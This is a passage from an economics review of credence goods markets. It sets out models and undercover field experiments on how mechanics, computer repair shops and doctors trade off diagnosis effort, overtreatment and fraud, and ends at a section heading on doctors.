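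Outcome-based pay is essential here. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's 2003 model, where pay cannot depend on success, separating diagnosis from treatment leaves the market inefficient, as Bester and Dahm acknowledge. Bester and Ouyang's *Optimal Procurement of a Credence Good Under Limited Liability* (2017) examines the case where clients can neither fine the expert nor observe which treatment the expert chooses. Separation still leaves clients better off in that case, but it may make undertreatment more or less likely, depending on how accurate the expert's information is.

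The idea may be impractical for gearboxes anyway. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* assumes that nobody can repair a fault without first diagnosing it, so a client who takes his diagnosis to a second expert pays for the same work twice. Medicine offers better cases. In the 2015 version of their paper, Bester and Dahm cite a report to the US Congress on doctors who acquired a financial interest in a costly radiation treatment for prostate cancer. The share of their prostate cancer patients whom they referred for it then rose from 37 to 56 per cent, although cheaper and equally appropriate treatments existed. The rise is good evidence that ownership affects referrals, but it does not show whether doctors without such an interest examine their patients more carefully, which was Wolinsky's question.

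### Clients who take the diagnosis elsewhere

So far the client has had to accept treatment from the expert or experts he signed up with. In practice, a driver who learns from one mechanic that his car only needs a new seal can have it fitted at a cheaper garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009) show in *Experts vs. discounters* that this freedom can drive careful diagnosis out of the market.

In the model, experts compete with discounters, who cannot diagnose and sell any remedy the client asks for at cost. An expert who diagnoses is always right, and a court can tell whether a remedy failed, so she can offer a warranty that makes it unprofitable to recommend the cheap remedy without diagnosing. For it also to be unprofitable to recommend the expensive remedy without diagnosing, she must earn more on the cheap remedy than on the expensive one, by at least the cost of diagnosis divided by the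 share of clients with the minor problem. With the laboratory's figures, that is 10 / 0.6, or about 16.7. Under competition, the expensive remedy sells at its cost of 60, the cheap one sells for 36.7, which is 16.7 above its cost, and the expert charges nothing for diagnosis.

The clients with minor problems thus pay for everyone's diagnosis, and they are the ones who can save by leaving. A discounter charges 20 for the cheap remedy, so a client will go there if doing so costs him less than 16.7 in time and trouble. (Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that this cost may include remorse at walking out on someone who has just helped him.) The expert is left with the clients who have major problems, on whom she earns nothing. Because she foresees this, she stops diagnosing. Undiagnosed clients then buy the expensive remedy from a discounter, at a loss of 14 each compared with a proper diagnosis.

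A garage could avoid this problem by charging 16.7 for the diagnosis and selling the expensive remedy below cost, for 43.3. Dulleck and Kerschbamer exclude this option because other sellers would buy up the underpriced remedies, and because an expert who loses money on a sale can falsely claim that the part is out of stock. More than twenty US states also restrict selling below cost.

If the cost of leaving is only slightly too low, the market may settle into an equilibrium in which the expert diagnoses only some of her clients. Suppose leaving costs the client 12. The expert then diagnoses about 81 per cent of her clients and tells the rest, without examining them, that they need the cheap remedy. This shirking keeps her in business, because her advice is now too unreliable to take to a discounter, who gives no warranty, so clients stay and pay her price. The clients who lose are the 8 in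 100 who have the major problem but get the cheap remedy, and their warranty pays them about 42.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer propose a contingent diagnostic fee, which the expert waives if the client buys from her. If she recommends the cheap remedy and he refuses it, he owes the fee; if he accepts, he pays only the 36.7. With a leaving cost of 12, any fee from 4.7 to 36.7 keeps him, since leaving would then cost him at least as much as staying. In equilibrium, nobody pays the fee and the expert diagnoses everyone. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that this is why car and computer repairers so often waive their inspection charge, but they offer no data to test this explanation against others, such as the waiver's appeal as a discount.

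In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's contract, a client who is told he needs the expensive remedy may leave without paying. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007), an earlier version of their paper, describes how an expert could abuse a fee without this clause. She could skip the diagnosis, recommend the expensive remedy, say that the parts will take several weeks to arrive, and collect the fee when the client goes elsewhere.

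Experts can also cause this trouble by competing with each other on price. According to *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022), unrestrained price competition can undermine liability rules that would otherwise motivate experts to diagnose.

### What a later failure reveals

Each of these contracts needs a sign of success that arrives after the expert has done her work, whether a client's report or a court's finding. So does a newer scheme for paying doctors. Bardey, de Donder and Leroux (2026), in *Incentivizing Physicians' Diagnostic Effort and Testing With Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, model doctors who examine a patient and then decide whether to order a more accurate test. Without intervention, the doctors examine too little and may test too much. A fixed payment per patient and a bonus for each one who gets the right treatment correct this, but someone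 must be able to tell which patients got the right treatment.

Like the laboratory's penalty, a payment based only on failures cannot catch a mechanic who replaces every gearbox without inspecting it. These contracts therefore also make the expensive remedy less profitable than a cheap one that works.

With the laboratory's mix of problems, a careful mechanic who follows a 90 per cent accurate diagnosis leaves 4 cars in 100 unrepaired, all through honest error. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, where diagnosis is perfect, a failed cheap remedy proves that the expert guessed. Bester and Dahm point out that it no longer proves this once a diagnosis can be wrong, so their expert owes the second repair whether she guessed or did her best. Owing the second repair can make her inspect the gearbox for two hours, but it cannot make her read the metal particles in the fluid correctly. If two hours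 of her best work yield a diagnosis that is right only 70 per cent of the time, then at δ = 0.9 the joint surplus is lower when she follows it than when she tries the cheap remedy on everyone, even if her time costs only 1.6, so the best contract for her would involve no diagnosis.

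## Ability, reputation and second opinions

A mechanic who carefully inspects a gearbox for two hours and still misreads the metal particles in the fluid needs more skill, which a contract cannot give her in time for the repair. Liu and colleagues model a market that includes such experts. An able expert always diagnoses correctly. A less able one is right with probability q, which is between one half and one, and she can do nothing to raise it. Diagnosis costs neither of them anything. Each expert knows her own ability, but the client knows only what share of experts are able. He can see which remedy he gets and whether it works, though at first he cannot prove a failure in court. Liu and colleagues have in mind urgent work, where experts must rely on the talent and experience they already have.

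### When a poor diagnostician should ignore her own finding

The threshold of about 65 per cent precision, below which an expert serves her clients best by giving all of them the expensive remedy, assumes that four clients in ten have the major problem. The formulas of Liu and colleagues also show how the best policy changes with the mix of clients. The costs and values here are again the laboratory's:

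| Expert's precision | Cheap remedy for all is best if the share with the major problem is below | Expensive remedy for all is best if that share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 60% | 20% | 35% |
| 70% | 13% | 46% |
| 80% | 8% | 59% |
| 90% | 4% | 77% |

Between the two shares, she should act on what she finds. A finding is worth following only if it is reliable enough to outweigh the evidence from the mix of clients. Suppose one client in ten has the major problem and the expert is right 60 per cent of the time. Among 100 clients she will diagnose 42 major problems, of which only 6 are real. Acting on those findings adds 42 × 40 = 1,680 to the cost of the remedies, but solving the 6 real problems is worth only 900, so her clients do better if she does the cheap job on everyone.

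### Experts whom clients cannot tell apart

Suppose that half of the experts are always right, the other half are right 60 per cent of the time, and four clients in ten have the major problem. In the basic model the client faces only one expert, who can charge him everything her service is worth. If he could see her ability, an able expert would earn 114 per client, and a less able one, who gives everybody the expensive remedy, would earn 90.

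Because clients cannot see an expert's ability, a less able expert can copy an able one's price list for free, and both earn the same. They earn at most 102 each per client, which is 12 less for the able expert and 12 more for the less able one than if ability were visible. A course that made a less able expert able would create 24 more in value per client, but she would keep none of it unless clients could tell that she had taken it. Certification that makes ability visible never lowers efficiency in this model and sometimes raises it.

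The market can settle into any of three patterns, each of them an equilibrium in which nobody gains by changing her behaviour alone. The figures are the joint surplus per client:

| How experts behave | Half of experts are able | Three-quarters are able |
|---|---|---|
| Able experts follow their findings, less able ones give everyone the expensive remedy | 102 | 108 |
| All experts follow their findings | 100.4 | 107.2 |
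| All experts give everyone the expensive remedy | 90 | 90 |

Equal mark-up prices can support the efficient pattern in the top row because an expert who earns the same on both remedies loses nothing by doing what suits the client. She must also be willing to do it. In the 2025 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues show that an efficient equilibrium always exists if experts who are indifferent between the remedies choose what is best for the client, as the Hippocratic oath might lead a doctor to do. It does not always exist if they follow their diagnostic findings, perhaps because a court or an insurer may ask to see them. A regulation obliging every expert to act on her diagnosis would therefore harm the clients of the least able experts.

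The bottom row is harder to understand, since an able expert there could offer something better and charge for it. She would have to post equal mark-up prices that earn her more than the usual 90. With these figures, if clients put the chance that an expert posting such prices is able below about 12 per cent, they will refuse to pay, and she will go back to fitting new gearboxes. She cannot prove them wrong, because a less able expert could copy any price list she posts.

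Adding able experts to such a market does not raise its surplus. When their share rises from a half to three-quarters, the surplus stays at 90 while the attainable surplus rises from 102 to 108, so relative efficiency, the share of the attainable surplus that the market achieves, falls from 88 to 83 per cent. Nobody is worse off, but the money spent training the extra experts is wasted. Raising the precision of the less able experts from 60 to 64 per cent also has no effect. Past 65 per cent, however, even an expert whom clients believe to be less able can offer them more than they would get if everyone received the expensive remedy, and the outcome in the bottom row is no longer an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues conclude that higher minimum standards can do more good than a larger share of excellent experts. The 2025 version mentions better education and AI diagnostic tools as ways to raise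 the minimum.

### What a small fine can do

Now suppose that a court can confirm a failed repair and fines the expert 10 for it. In the bottom row, every expert charges 150 for the expensive remedy and earns 90. An able expert could earn more by keeping that price and offering the cheap remedy at 112, for a profit of 92. When she finds a minor problem, she does the cheap job and earns 2 more than she would on the expensive one. When she finds a major problem, she does the expensive job, because the fine of 10 would outweigh the extra 2 from the cheap one. She averages 91.2, compared with 90 for the other experts.

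A less able expert with the same price list would do the expensive job on every car. Even when her diagnosis indicates a minor problem, there is a 31 per cent chance that the problem is major, so the cheap job brings in 2 and costs 3.1 in expected fines. The client can work this out. At worst he pays 150 for a repair that is certain to work and is worth 150 to him, and at best he pays 112, so doubts about the expert's ability need not put him off. Without the fine, any selfish expert with this price list would do the cheap job on every car and the client would stay away.

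By this reasoning, Liu and colleagues find that even small fines, or warranties that pay the client the same amount, eliminate the inefficient equilibria. The penalty had to be much larger in the Innsbruck market because it had to induce experts to pay for a diagnosis. In Liu and colleagues' market, the fine only gives each expert a reason to choose the remedy that suits her ability, without making her more accurate. The effects of a large fine are less predictable. According to the 2025 version, it may lead able and less able experts to post different prices, with efficient or inefficient results.

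The scheme depends on the less able expert knowing that she is less able. If her diagnoses are right 60 per cent of the time but she believes they are right 90 per cent of the time, she will estimate the chance that an apparently minor problem is really major at 7 per cent instead of 31. She then expects to gain 2 from doing the cheap job and lose 0.7 in fines, so she trusts her diagnosis and leaves many major problems unsolved. In the model's main equilibria, too, a less able expert chooses the right policy only because she knows her own limits.

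### Reputation when a failure may be bad luck

Clients can also punish an expert without a court, by going elsewhere. But since honest experts fail too when diagnosis is fallible, the client has to judge from how often. Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, set up a market in which one expert in three is able and right 75 per cent of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. If experts follow their findings, a client who starts with a 33 per cent belief that his expert is able should revise it like this after one visit:

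| What the client sees | How often with an able expert | How often with a less able one | Belief that she is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap repair fails | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Expensive repair works | 45% | 50% | 31% |
| Cheap repair works | 45% | 30% | 43% |

On these figures, a client needs about 35 visits, on average, before the evidence shifts the odds tenfold, and few people take a car to the same garage that often. A public record of a busy garage would cover 35 visits within days, but it would need honest reports, and a client can lie about a failure.

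A less able expert could avoid failures by doing the expensive job on every car. Clients who expect this of less able experts, and who keep count, will soon suspect her, because an able expert would do the cheap job on more than half of their visits. After four expensive repairs in a row, their belief that she is able should fall from 33 to 2 per cent.

In the experiment, clients reacted mostly to failures. Erlei and Meub recruited 300 people online and put them in groups of three experts and three clients, with the same costs and values as in Innsbruck. The price of the expensive remedy was fixed at 100, and each expert set the price of the cheap one at 40, 60 or 80. Over the first ten rounds, clients whose repair had failed were 38 percentage points more likely to change expert in the next round. Clients who had received an unnecessary expensive repair were about 5 points more likely to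 do so, which is not a statistically reliable difference. They could not know that the repair was unnecessary, so a weak reaction to one such visit is reasonable. But if clients never consider these visits together, reputation works like a penalty for failures and rewards experts who fit new gearboxes without checking whether they are needed. By the tenth round, able experts had no more clients than the others.

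The same rounds are relevant to the fear that markets get stuck giving every client the expensive remedy. Theory predicted only that pattern, with experts pricing the cheap remedy at 40, which makes the expensive one more profitable. The experts did not coordinate on it. They chose that price list 28 per cent of the time, although it became more common. They most often priced the cheap remedy at 80, which makes it the more profitable one, and about three in ten clients with the major problem got the cheap remedy.

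### Why an able expert may refuse help

After ten rounds, experts could pay 10 per round to raise their diagnostic precision to 90 per cent. Clients covered this cost through higher prices and saw which experts had paid. In some groups, experts paid for training, which replaced their old level of skill. In others, they rented an algorithm that they were free to ignore.

With equal mark-up prices, a client expects to gain 57 from an expert who has paid for the algorithm and uses it well. He expects the same gain from an able expert who has not paid for it, because she charges less, but only 40 from a less able expert who has not paid. An able expert therefore loses nothing by refusing the algorithm if clients recognize her ability, and refusing may help them recognize it. A less able expert can also refuse, but over repeated visits her failures will give clients reason to doubt her. Training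 cannot signal ability in this way because all experts are equally good after it.

The results fit this account. Able and less able experts bought training equally often. In the first round the algorithm was available, 84 per cent of the less able experts rented it, compared with 56 per cent of the able ones. Able experts who seldom rented it tended to choose equal mark-up prices, while those who often rented it tended to price the cheap remedy at 80.

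In a second experiment, with 312 new participants and a rent of 12, the gap was 90 to 52 per cent when 15 rounds remained. When only one round remained, and experts had no reputation to build, the gap was 79 to 67 per cent and no longer statistically reliable. In the small subgroup of able experts who believed that clients read refusal as a mark of skill, nobody rented in the long version and half did in the short one. Most experts expected clients to think better of someone who rented the algorithm, and about half of the clients said they did.

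Refusing the algorithm did little harm here because renting it cost almost as much as it was worth. For an able expert, raising precision from 75 to 90 per cent is worth 10.2 to the client and costs 10. If the rent were 2, a client would expect 65 from an expert who used the algorithm well. He would prefer her to an able expert who refused it, unless he thought she would probably ignore it, and refusal would no longer be profitable. A cheap and accurate aid should therefore spread even among able experts, at least if clients know how good it is. Erlei and Meub find no stable equilibrium in which able experts refuse and less able experts rent, because the less able have reason to imitate the able. They do find stable equilibria in which only the able expert rents, which is the reverse of what clients need. In the experiment, the algorithm raised the market's efficiency only from 61 to 63 per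 cent after its cost, partly because less able experts who rented it moved towards prices that reward undertreatment.

Doctors may avoid tests for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 model by Tinglong Dai and Shubhranshu Singh in which an able doctor who cares about her reputation among her peers may skip a perfectly accurate test, even when her patient would benefit from it.

### Second opinions as a motive for effort

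A car owner who doubts a mechanic's diagnosis can ask another mechanic instead of waiting for the car to break down again. In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's 2003 model, experts have no reason to lie but may not bother to look, and the possibility of a second opinion motivates them to diagnose. The client's problem can be any of a continuum of faults, so a careless guess is almost never right and two careless guesses almost never match. A client who hears the same answer twice can therefore trust it, and an expert who guesses loses the job because no other expert confirms her answer.

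The threat of a second opinion cannot make every expert diligent. If it did, clients would stop buying second opinions, and nothing would catch an expert who guessed. Erlei and Meub note in their summary of the model that price competition further weakens the motive to diagnose carefully. Suppose a diagnosis costs a mechanic 10, and a correct one wins her the job half the time because the client picks one of the two mechanics who agree. Diagnosing pays only if the mark-up on the job is above 20. If rivals undercut each other until it is 15, no mechanic will do the diagnosis. Fixed prices can therefore give clients better diagnoses than free competition does.

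Schneider and Bizer (2017), in *Effects of Qualification in Expert Markets with Price Competition and Endogenous Verifiability*, model a market whose experts differ in ability. In Liu and colleagues' summary, every expert who makes the effort is right. Without effort, an able expert is still sometimes right, but a less able one never is. The market needs fixed prices to reach the best outcome possible when effort is hidden only if too few experts are able. Schneider and Bizer then tested the model in an experiment. The market did better than the theory predicted, but a larger share of able experts raised efficiency only when prices were fixed. Under price competition, a larger share made no difference or even lowered efficiency.

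### Suspicion and honest error

Second opinions work less well when some experts are dishonest. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which some experts always report what they find, while opportunists recommend whatever pays best. A client can make at most two visits, and returning to the same expert costs him less than finding a new one. An opportunist may then recommend a cheap repair for a serious fault. The client accepts because it is cheap, the repair fails, and he comes back for the expensive one.

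Clients who foresee this reject some recommendations of the cheap remedy when serious faults are common. With mark-ups of 40 and 60, they accept only 60 per cent of those they receive on a first visit. They cannot tell which experts are honest, so they also reject some recommendations that are correct. Seeking a second opinion may not help them, because an opportunist recommends the expensive remedy to everyone on a second visit, knowing that the client will accept.

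In this model it is the fear of opportunists that makes clients reject good advice, and honest error can either strengthen or weaken their suspicion. Take the equilibrium in which opportunists always recommend the opposite of what they find. If a share s of experts is honest and every diagnosis is wrong with probability ε, a recommendation is right with probability

s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε = s + ε(1 − 2s)

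If dishonest experts always misreport their diagnosis and 80 per cent of experts are honest, an error rate of 10 per cent lowers the chance that a recommendation is correct from 80 to 74 per cent. If only 30 per cent are honest, the same error rate raises it from 30 to 34 per cent, because some lies are accidentally true. Xu and colleagues find that error increases deliberate mistreatment where fewer than half of experts are honest, since clients trust recommendations more and opportunists exploit this. Where nearly all experts are honest, error makes clients warier, and opportunists have to be more truthful. Xu and colleagues also note that the possibility of error gives experts a partial excuse in court, since a failed repair may be an honest mistake.

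### What agreement between two experts is worth

Two honest, careful mechanics can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each has to choose between two answers and is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 cases out of 100, both are wrong in 4, and they disagree in 32. They are therefore wrong in 5.9 per cent of the 68 cases in which they agree.

Their errors may not be independent, however. The same misleading particles in the fluid can fool both of them, or they may have learned from the same manual. If their errors have correlation ρ, and e is the error rate of each, both are wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). For e = 0.2 this gives:

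| Correlation of errors | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 24% | 8% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% | 14.3% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 8% | 16% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

When experts' errors are correlated, the experts agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Near-constant agreement among mechanics may therefore be a reason for a client to trust it less. It also matters what they agree on. If four clients in ten have the major problem and the correlation is 0.5, two mechanics who both recommend the cheap repair are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and two who both recommend a new gearbox are wrong 20 per cent of the time. Mechanics who fit every car with a new gearbox always agree, whether they do so out of greed or because they know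 their own diagnoses are unreliable.

A second mechanic who knows what the first one found may lean towards the same answer, so withholding the first diagnosis can help a client avoid a repeated error. Telling her that she is the second may still help protect the client against fraud. In a model by Xu and colleagues, clients can be worse off when experts cannot see whether a client has already consulted someone else. Field experiments on repairs have measured what clients gain from a second opinion, and researchers have also measured how much the errors of different AI models overlap.

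When two equally accurate experts disagree, their answers cancel out and the client knows no more than he did at the start. With the laboratory's figures, he should then choose the expensive remedy. A second opinion therefore changes his decision only when the first mechanic recommends the cheap repair and the second does not. On average, it is worth 3.2 if the mechanics' errors are independent and 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5. Under the Innsbruck cost formula, a diagnosis with 80 per cent precision costs 3.6, so the second opinion is not worth buying in either case. Raising the first mechanic's precision to 90 per cent would cost 2.8 and be worth 6.8, but this does not help a client whose mechanic cannot improve.

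When an unsolved problem is more expensive, correlation between mechanics' errors can make a second opinion worthless. If it costs the client 500 instead of 150, he should not trust a single mechanic who recommends the cheap repair, because a 14 per cent risk of losing 500 is an expected loss of 70, and the repair saves only 40. If two mechanics whose errors are independent both recommend it, the risk falls to 4 per cent, an expected loss of 20, and he can accept the cheap repair. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the risk is 10 per cent, an expected loss of 50, and he should buy the new gearbox whatever they tell him.

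## Separating incompetence from cheating in repair shops

In a laboratory market, the researcher decides what is wrong with each client's car. Outside the laboratory, she can also control the fault by planting one in a working car or computer. She then sends it to a shop with an undercover customer and compares the bill with the repair it needed. This shows that a shop went wrong, but not why. To find out why, she has to change what the shop gains by cheating while keeping the fault the same. For example, she might have half of the customers mention that an insurer will pay.

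Suppose a share m of shops would get the repair wrong even if they were honest, through too little skill or too little effort, and a share f of the others cheat. The researcher sees an error rate of

m + (1 − m)f

Suppose a researcher takes test computers to repair shops that make mistakes through incompetence or low effort in 10 per cent of visits. The shops also cheat in 5 per cent of visits when the customer is uninsured and 25 per cent when the customer is insured. If mistakes and cheating occur independently, the researcher will see errors in 14.5 per cent of uninsured visits and 32.5 per cent of insured ones. Insurance doesn't affect a technician's competence, so she can attribute at least the 18-point difference to cheating. Incompetence and low effort account for at most the remaining 14.5 points, but she can't tell how much of that is also cheating.

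The direction of an error also helps distinguish incompetence from cheating. A shop that overlooks a fault it could have charged to fix loses income, so greed does not explain the error.

### When the insurer pays

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, tested computer repair shops in Austria. They disabled one of the two memory chips in identical computers. According to TechSpot, the computers then showed a startup message that correctly pointed to the memory. Every customer asked for an itemized bill, and half said they needed it because insurance was covering the repair. Customers who didn't mention insurance paid about €70 on average, and those who did paid over 80 per cent more. The difference came mainly from unnecessary parts and overcharged working time.

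On these figures, at least 44 per cent of the average insured bill was due to the insurance. The other €70 covers the new chip, honest labour and any cheating that uninsured customers also faced, and comparing insured with uninsured bills does not show how much each contributed.

Some of the response to insurance may not be fraud. In a laboratory experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, experts bought slightly less diagnosis for insured clients, so a mechanic might replace both chips to avoid testing them. But the answer was already on the screen, so skipping the tests would have saved her little effort. Caution is harder to rule out. An honest mechanic who is unsure of the second chip may replace it only when the customer pays nothing for it. When the researchers asked 15 repair shops why insured customers pay more, most chose the answer that such customers care less about keeping costs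 down, which either a cautious mechanic or a cheat could say. The extra working time is better evidence of cheating. The job takes equally long whoever pays, so the mechanics either did not work the extra hours or did not need to.

About 95 per cent of the shops repaired the computer. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) puts the number of shops at 61 and reports that the few that advised replacing the machine were evenly distributed. Incompetence would produce an even distribution, but about three shops are too few to show a pattern.

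### A customer who guesses wrong

In a later experiment the researchers varied how much the customer seemed to know. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, loosened the memory modules in laptops and sent them to 119 shops in five German cities. They chose an easy fault because they wanted to study fraud and keep incompetence out of it. A mechanic who opens the laptop sees the loose modules and pushes them back, and she needs no new parts. Of 30 shops they surveyed later, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose. The customer's email to the shop differed from group to group:

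| What the customer added to the request | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | €38.21 |
| A correct guess, that the memory modules were at fault | €44.85 |
| A request to call if the repair would cost more than €50 | €47.09 |
| A wrong guess, that the main board was at fault | €84.50 (€67.10 without one bill for €450) |
| A request to call if the repair would cost more than €200 | €86.86 |

The increases for the correct guess and the low limit are not statistically reliable, but the other two are. A wrong guess could in principle mislead an honest mechanic into checking the main board, but the email with the €200 limit could not have done so because it named no fault, and prices rose at least as much.

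Higher prices alone do not establish fraud, since a shop may charge more for the same work, but the bills also list the repairs each shop claimed to have done. Shops listed repairs unrelated to the planted fault in 5 of 71 cases (7 per cent) when the customer said nothing, guessed the fault correctly or set the low limit, and in 10 of 46 (22 per cent) when he guessed wrongly or set the high limit of €200. About two-thirds of the needless work in those 46 cases was a response to what the customer wrote. The remaining third might be honest error or fraud. If it was all honest error, about 16 per cent of the shops that did not make such errors cheated; if it was all fraud, 22 per cent of all shops did. A shop might also have read the €200 limit as permission to do extra work, though this does not explain the needless repairs that followed a wrong guess.

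The researchers also estimate that roughly 40 per cent of shops mistreated customers who wrote nothing extra, because that many charged more than €36.47, the average fee for a diagnosis. This is weak evidence, since fees differ between shops and in most trades many sellers charge more than the average. Their evidence from online reviews is better. Shops with more bad reviews charged more. The difference was largest when the customer had guessed wrongly or set the high limit, whereas a shop that was merely expensive would have been expensive for everyone.

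### A fault that many shops could not repair

In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) made the diagnosis harder by destroying both memory modules in desktop computers with the kind of igniter found in cigarette lighters. The computers would not start and only beeped, in a code that a mechanic could look up on the manufacturer's website. Undercover customers took them to 103 shops in four German cities, two of which did not repair hardware. Some customers didn't mention another shop, some said another shop had found a hardware problem, and some said another shop had found one and called it irreparable.

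| | No second opinion mentioned | "Hardware problem" | "Irreparable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 33 | 34 | 34 |
| Repaired the computer | 25 (76%) | 23 (68%) | 27 (79%) |
| Average price of a successful repair | €188.73 | €211.73 | €242.30 |

The success rates did not differ reliably, but customers who mentioned another opinion paid reliably more, by about 20 per cent on average. Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on his second visit to accept whatever it proposes, or may take him for a novice if he repeats a wrong diagnosis. They attribute the failed repairs to lack of skill, since almost anyone can open a computer repair shop and the failure rate did not vary with what the customer said.

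The groups are small, so this is only moderate support. When the two groups that mentioned another shop are compared with the one that did not, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about 16.

The failures probably did not cost the shops money, either. Two new modules cost about €156 at the prices the researchers found online, which leaves about €33 of the average bill of €188.73. Shops charged €37.90 on average for a diagnosis alone. A shop that paid retail prices for memory could therefore earn as much by giving up and charging for the diagnosis as by doing the repair.

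The advice the unsuccessful shops gave is more telling. Of the 26, nine sent the customer to another shop, which would be odd for a cheat. The other 17 recommended a new computer, and some may have hoped to sell him one. Their best chance would have been with a customer who had already heard that his machine was irreparable. The cost estimates in the working-paper version of *Reveal it or conceal it* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2020) imply that only 4 of the 34 shops with such a customer recommended replacement, about the same share as when the customer mentioned no other shop (4 of 33). Nine of 34 did so when he mentioned only a hardware problem. These numbers are small, but shops do not appear to have used the earlier diagnosis as an excuse to sell a computer.

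The three computer experiments can also be compared with one another, because they involved the same trade and similar machines while the difficulty of the fault changed:

| Experiment | Planted fault | What the mechanic could see | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerschbamer and colleagues, on guesses and price limits | Both modules loose | The modules, on opening the laptop | About 98% |
| Kerschbamer and colleagues, on insurance | One of two modules dead | A message on the screen | About 95% |
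| Bindra and colleagues | Both modules dead | Nothing, but a beep code | About 75% |

A drop of about 20 points as the fault gets harder is what one would expect if shops lack skill or do not try hard enough. The comparison is loose, since the experiments were run in different years and cities. A harder fault also gives a dishonest technician a better excuse, because nobody can prove that she understood the beeps.

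According to the working paper, a customer also saves money by getting a second opinion without telling either shop about the other. If he follows one shop's advice, he can expect to spend €277, including the cost of a new computer if the shop recommends one. If he visits two shops and takes the cheaper offer, he can expect to spend €223. Lower repair prices account for little of the saving. The cheaper of two quotes is on average €27 lower than a single quote, which is less than the cost of another diagnosis. The customer gains because two shops seldom both tell him to replace the computer, so the second opinion protects him mainly against a wrong diagnosis.

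### Missed faults in cars

Garages can lose money by missing faults during a routine inspection. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2018) uses undercover tests by the German Automobile Association, which prepared cars with five faults: a dead number-plate lamp, a soft spare tyre, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a headlight pointing at the ground. Every carmaker's inspection guidelines include these checks. The figures here come from an earlier version (Rasch and Waibel, 2015), which covers 134 garages.

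The garages found an average of 4.24 out of five faults, so they missed about 100 of 670 faults. Six garages, or 4.5 per cent, charged for repairs they had not done. Most of the recorded errors therefore cost the garages revenue. These results do not show that fraud is rare, because the association recorded overcharging only when a garage billed for more repairs than it had made. It could not detect an inflated price for a repair the garage did make.

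Rasch and Waibel measure a garage's competence by the number of faults it found. The six garages that overcharged found 3.0 on average, and the others found 4.3. In Rasch and Waibel's model, a competent garage has lower costs and so has more to lose when an inflated recommendation drives a customer away. Skipped work could explain the association more simply. A mechanic who ticks off "coolant topped up" without opening the bonnet misses the fault and bills for the repair, so the same skipped work counts as both incompetence and fraud. Rasch and Waibel also cannot tell intended overcharging from a billing mistake, and they assume that garages know what they bill. A careless garage would miss more faults and make more billing mistakes.

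The researchers also tested whether overcharging rises with the gain from it. Garages within 1,500 metres of a motorway, which serve more stranded drivers who will never come back, were about 8 percentage points more likely to overcharge. That estimate rests on six cases and is no longer statistically reliable when the researchers add 25 garages from a single chain. The published version of the paper concentrates on competition, which appears to reduce overcharging.

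Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, took a test car with planted defects to garages, sometimes as a one-time customer and sometimes as a potential regular. Many mechanics missed defects, and many recommended unnecessary work. Rasch and Waibel report that garages overcharged in only 3 of 51 visits, by $32 on average. The prospect of repeat business affected the diagnosis fee but did not significantly improve the repairs.

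In the undercover test, errors that are equally common whether or not the customer might return suggest incompetence or low effort. But a dishonest garage may have no reason to treat a regular customer differently, because he cannot recognize an unnecessary repair any better than a stranger can. Repeat business can even reward dishonesty. Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) found that Californian drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions-testing firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it, which gives firms a reason to be lenient. Comparing insured and uninsured customers is a better test, because the shop knows that insured customers will not mind the bill.

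In Schneider's data, garages with more free capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair. This suggests cheating, because a garage with idle mechanics gains more from unnecessary work, but mechanics with time to spare may also look harder and find more faults. His results cannot be divided into shares of fraud and error, since an honest mechanic may also replace a doubtful part to be safe, as in Liu and colleagues' model.

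None of these experiments distinguishes mechanics who could not have found the fault from those who did not bother to look. Bindra and colleagues' IT department told them that an expert should need less than ten minutes to diagnose the dead memory modules. A shop that failed may not have known that the beeps had a meaning, or may have known but not spent the ten minutes. To find out which, researchers would have to test what mechanics know separately from what they do for customers, as others have done with doctors.

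## Separating incompetence from cheating in medicine

Researchers can test what a doctor knows with a vignette, in which one of them plays a patient and she asks whatever she would ask in her clinic, then names a diagnosis and a treatment. To find out what she does in practice, they send an actor to her clinic with the same complaint and a script of answers, and she takes him for an ordinary patient. If she treats the vignette correctly and the actor wrongly, she knew the right treatment but didn't give it. Health economists call the difference between what doctors know and what they do the know-do gap.

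A doctor may fall short of her own knowledge because she earns more by selling a drug, but also because she does not bother to ask questions, because the patient seems to expect a prescription, or because her clinic lacks the right test. The gap between what she knows and what she does is therefore not a measure of fraud. A vignette shows what she does not know, at least if she tries her best while someone is watching. Separating the causes of the gap requires a further comparison, in which her knowledge stays the same and her pay changes.

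### The same doctor in two clinics

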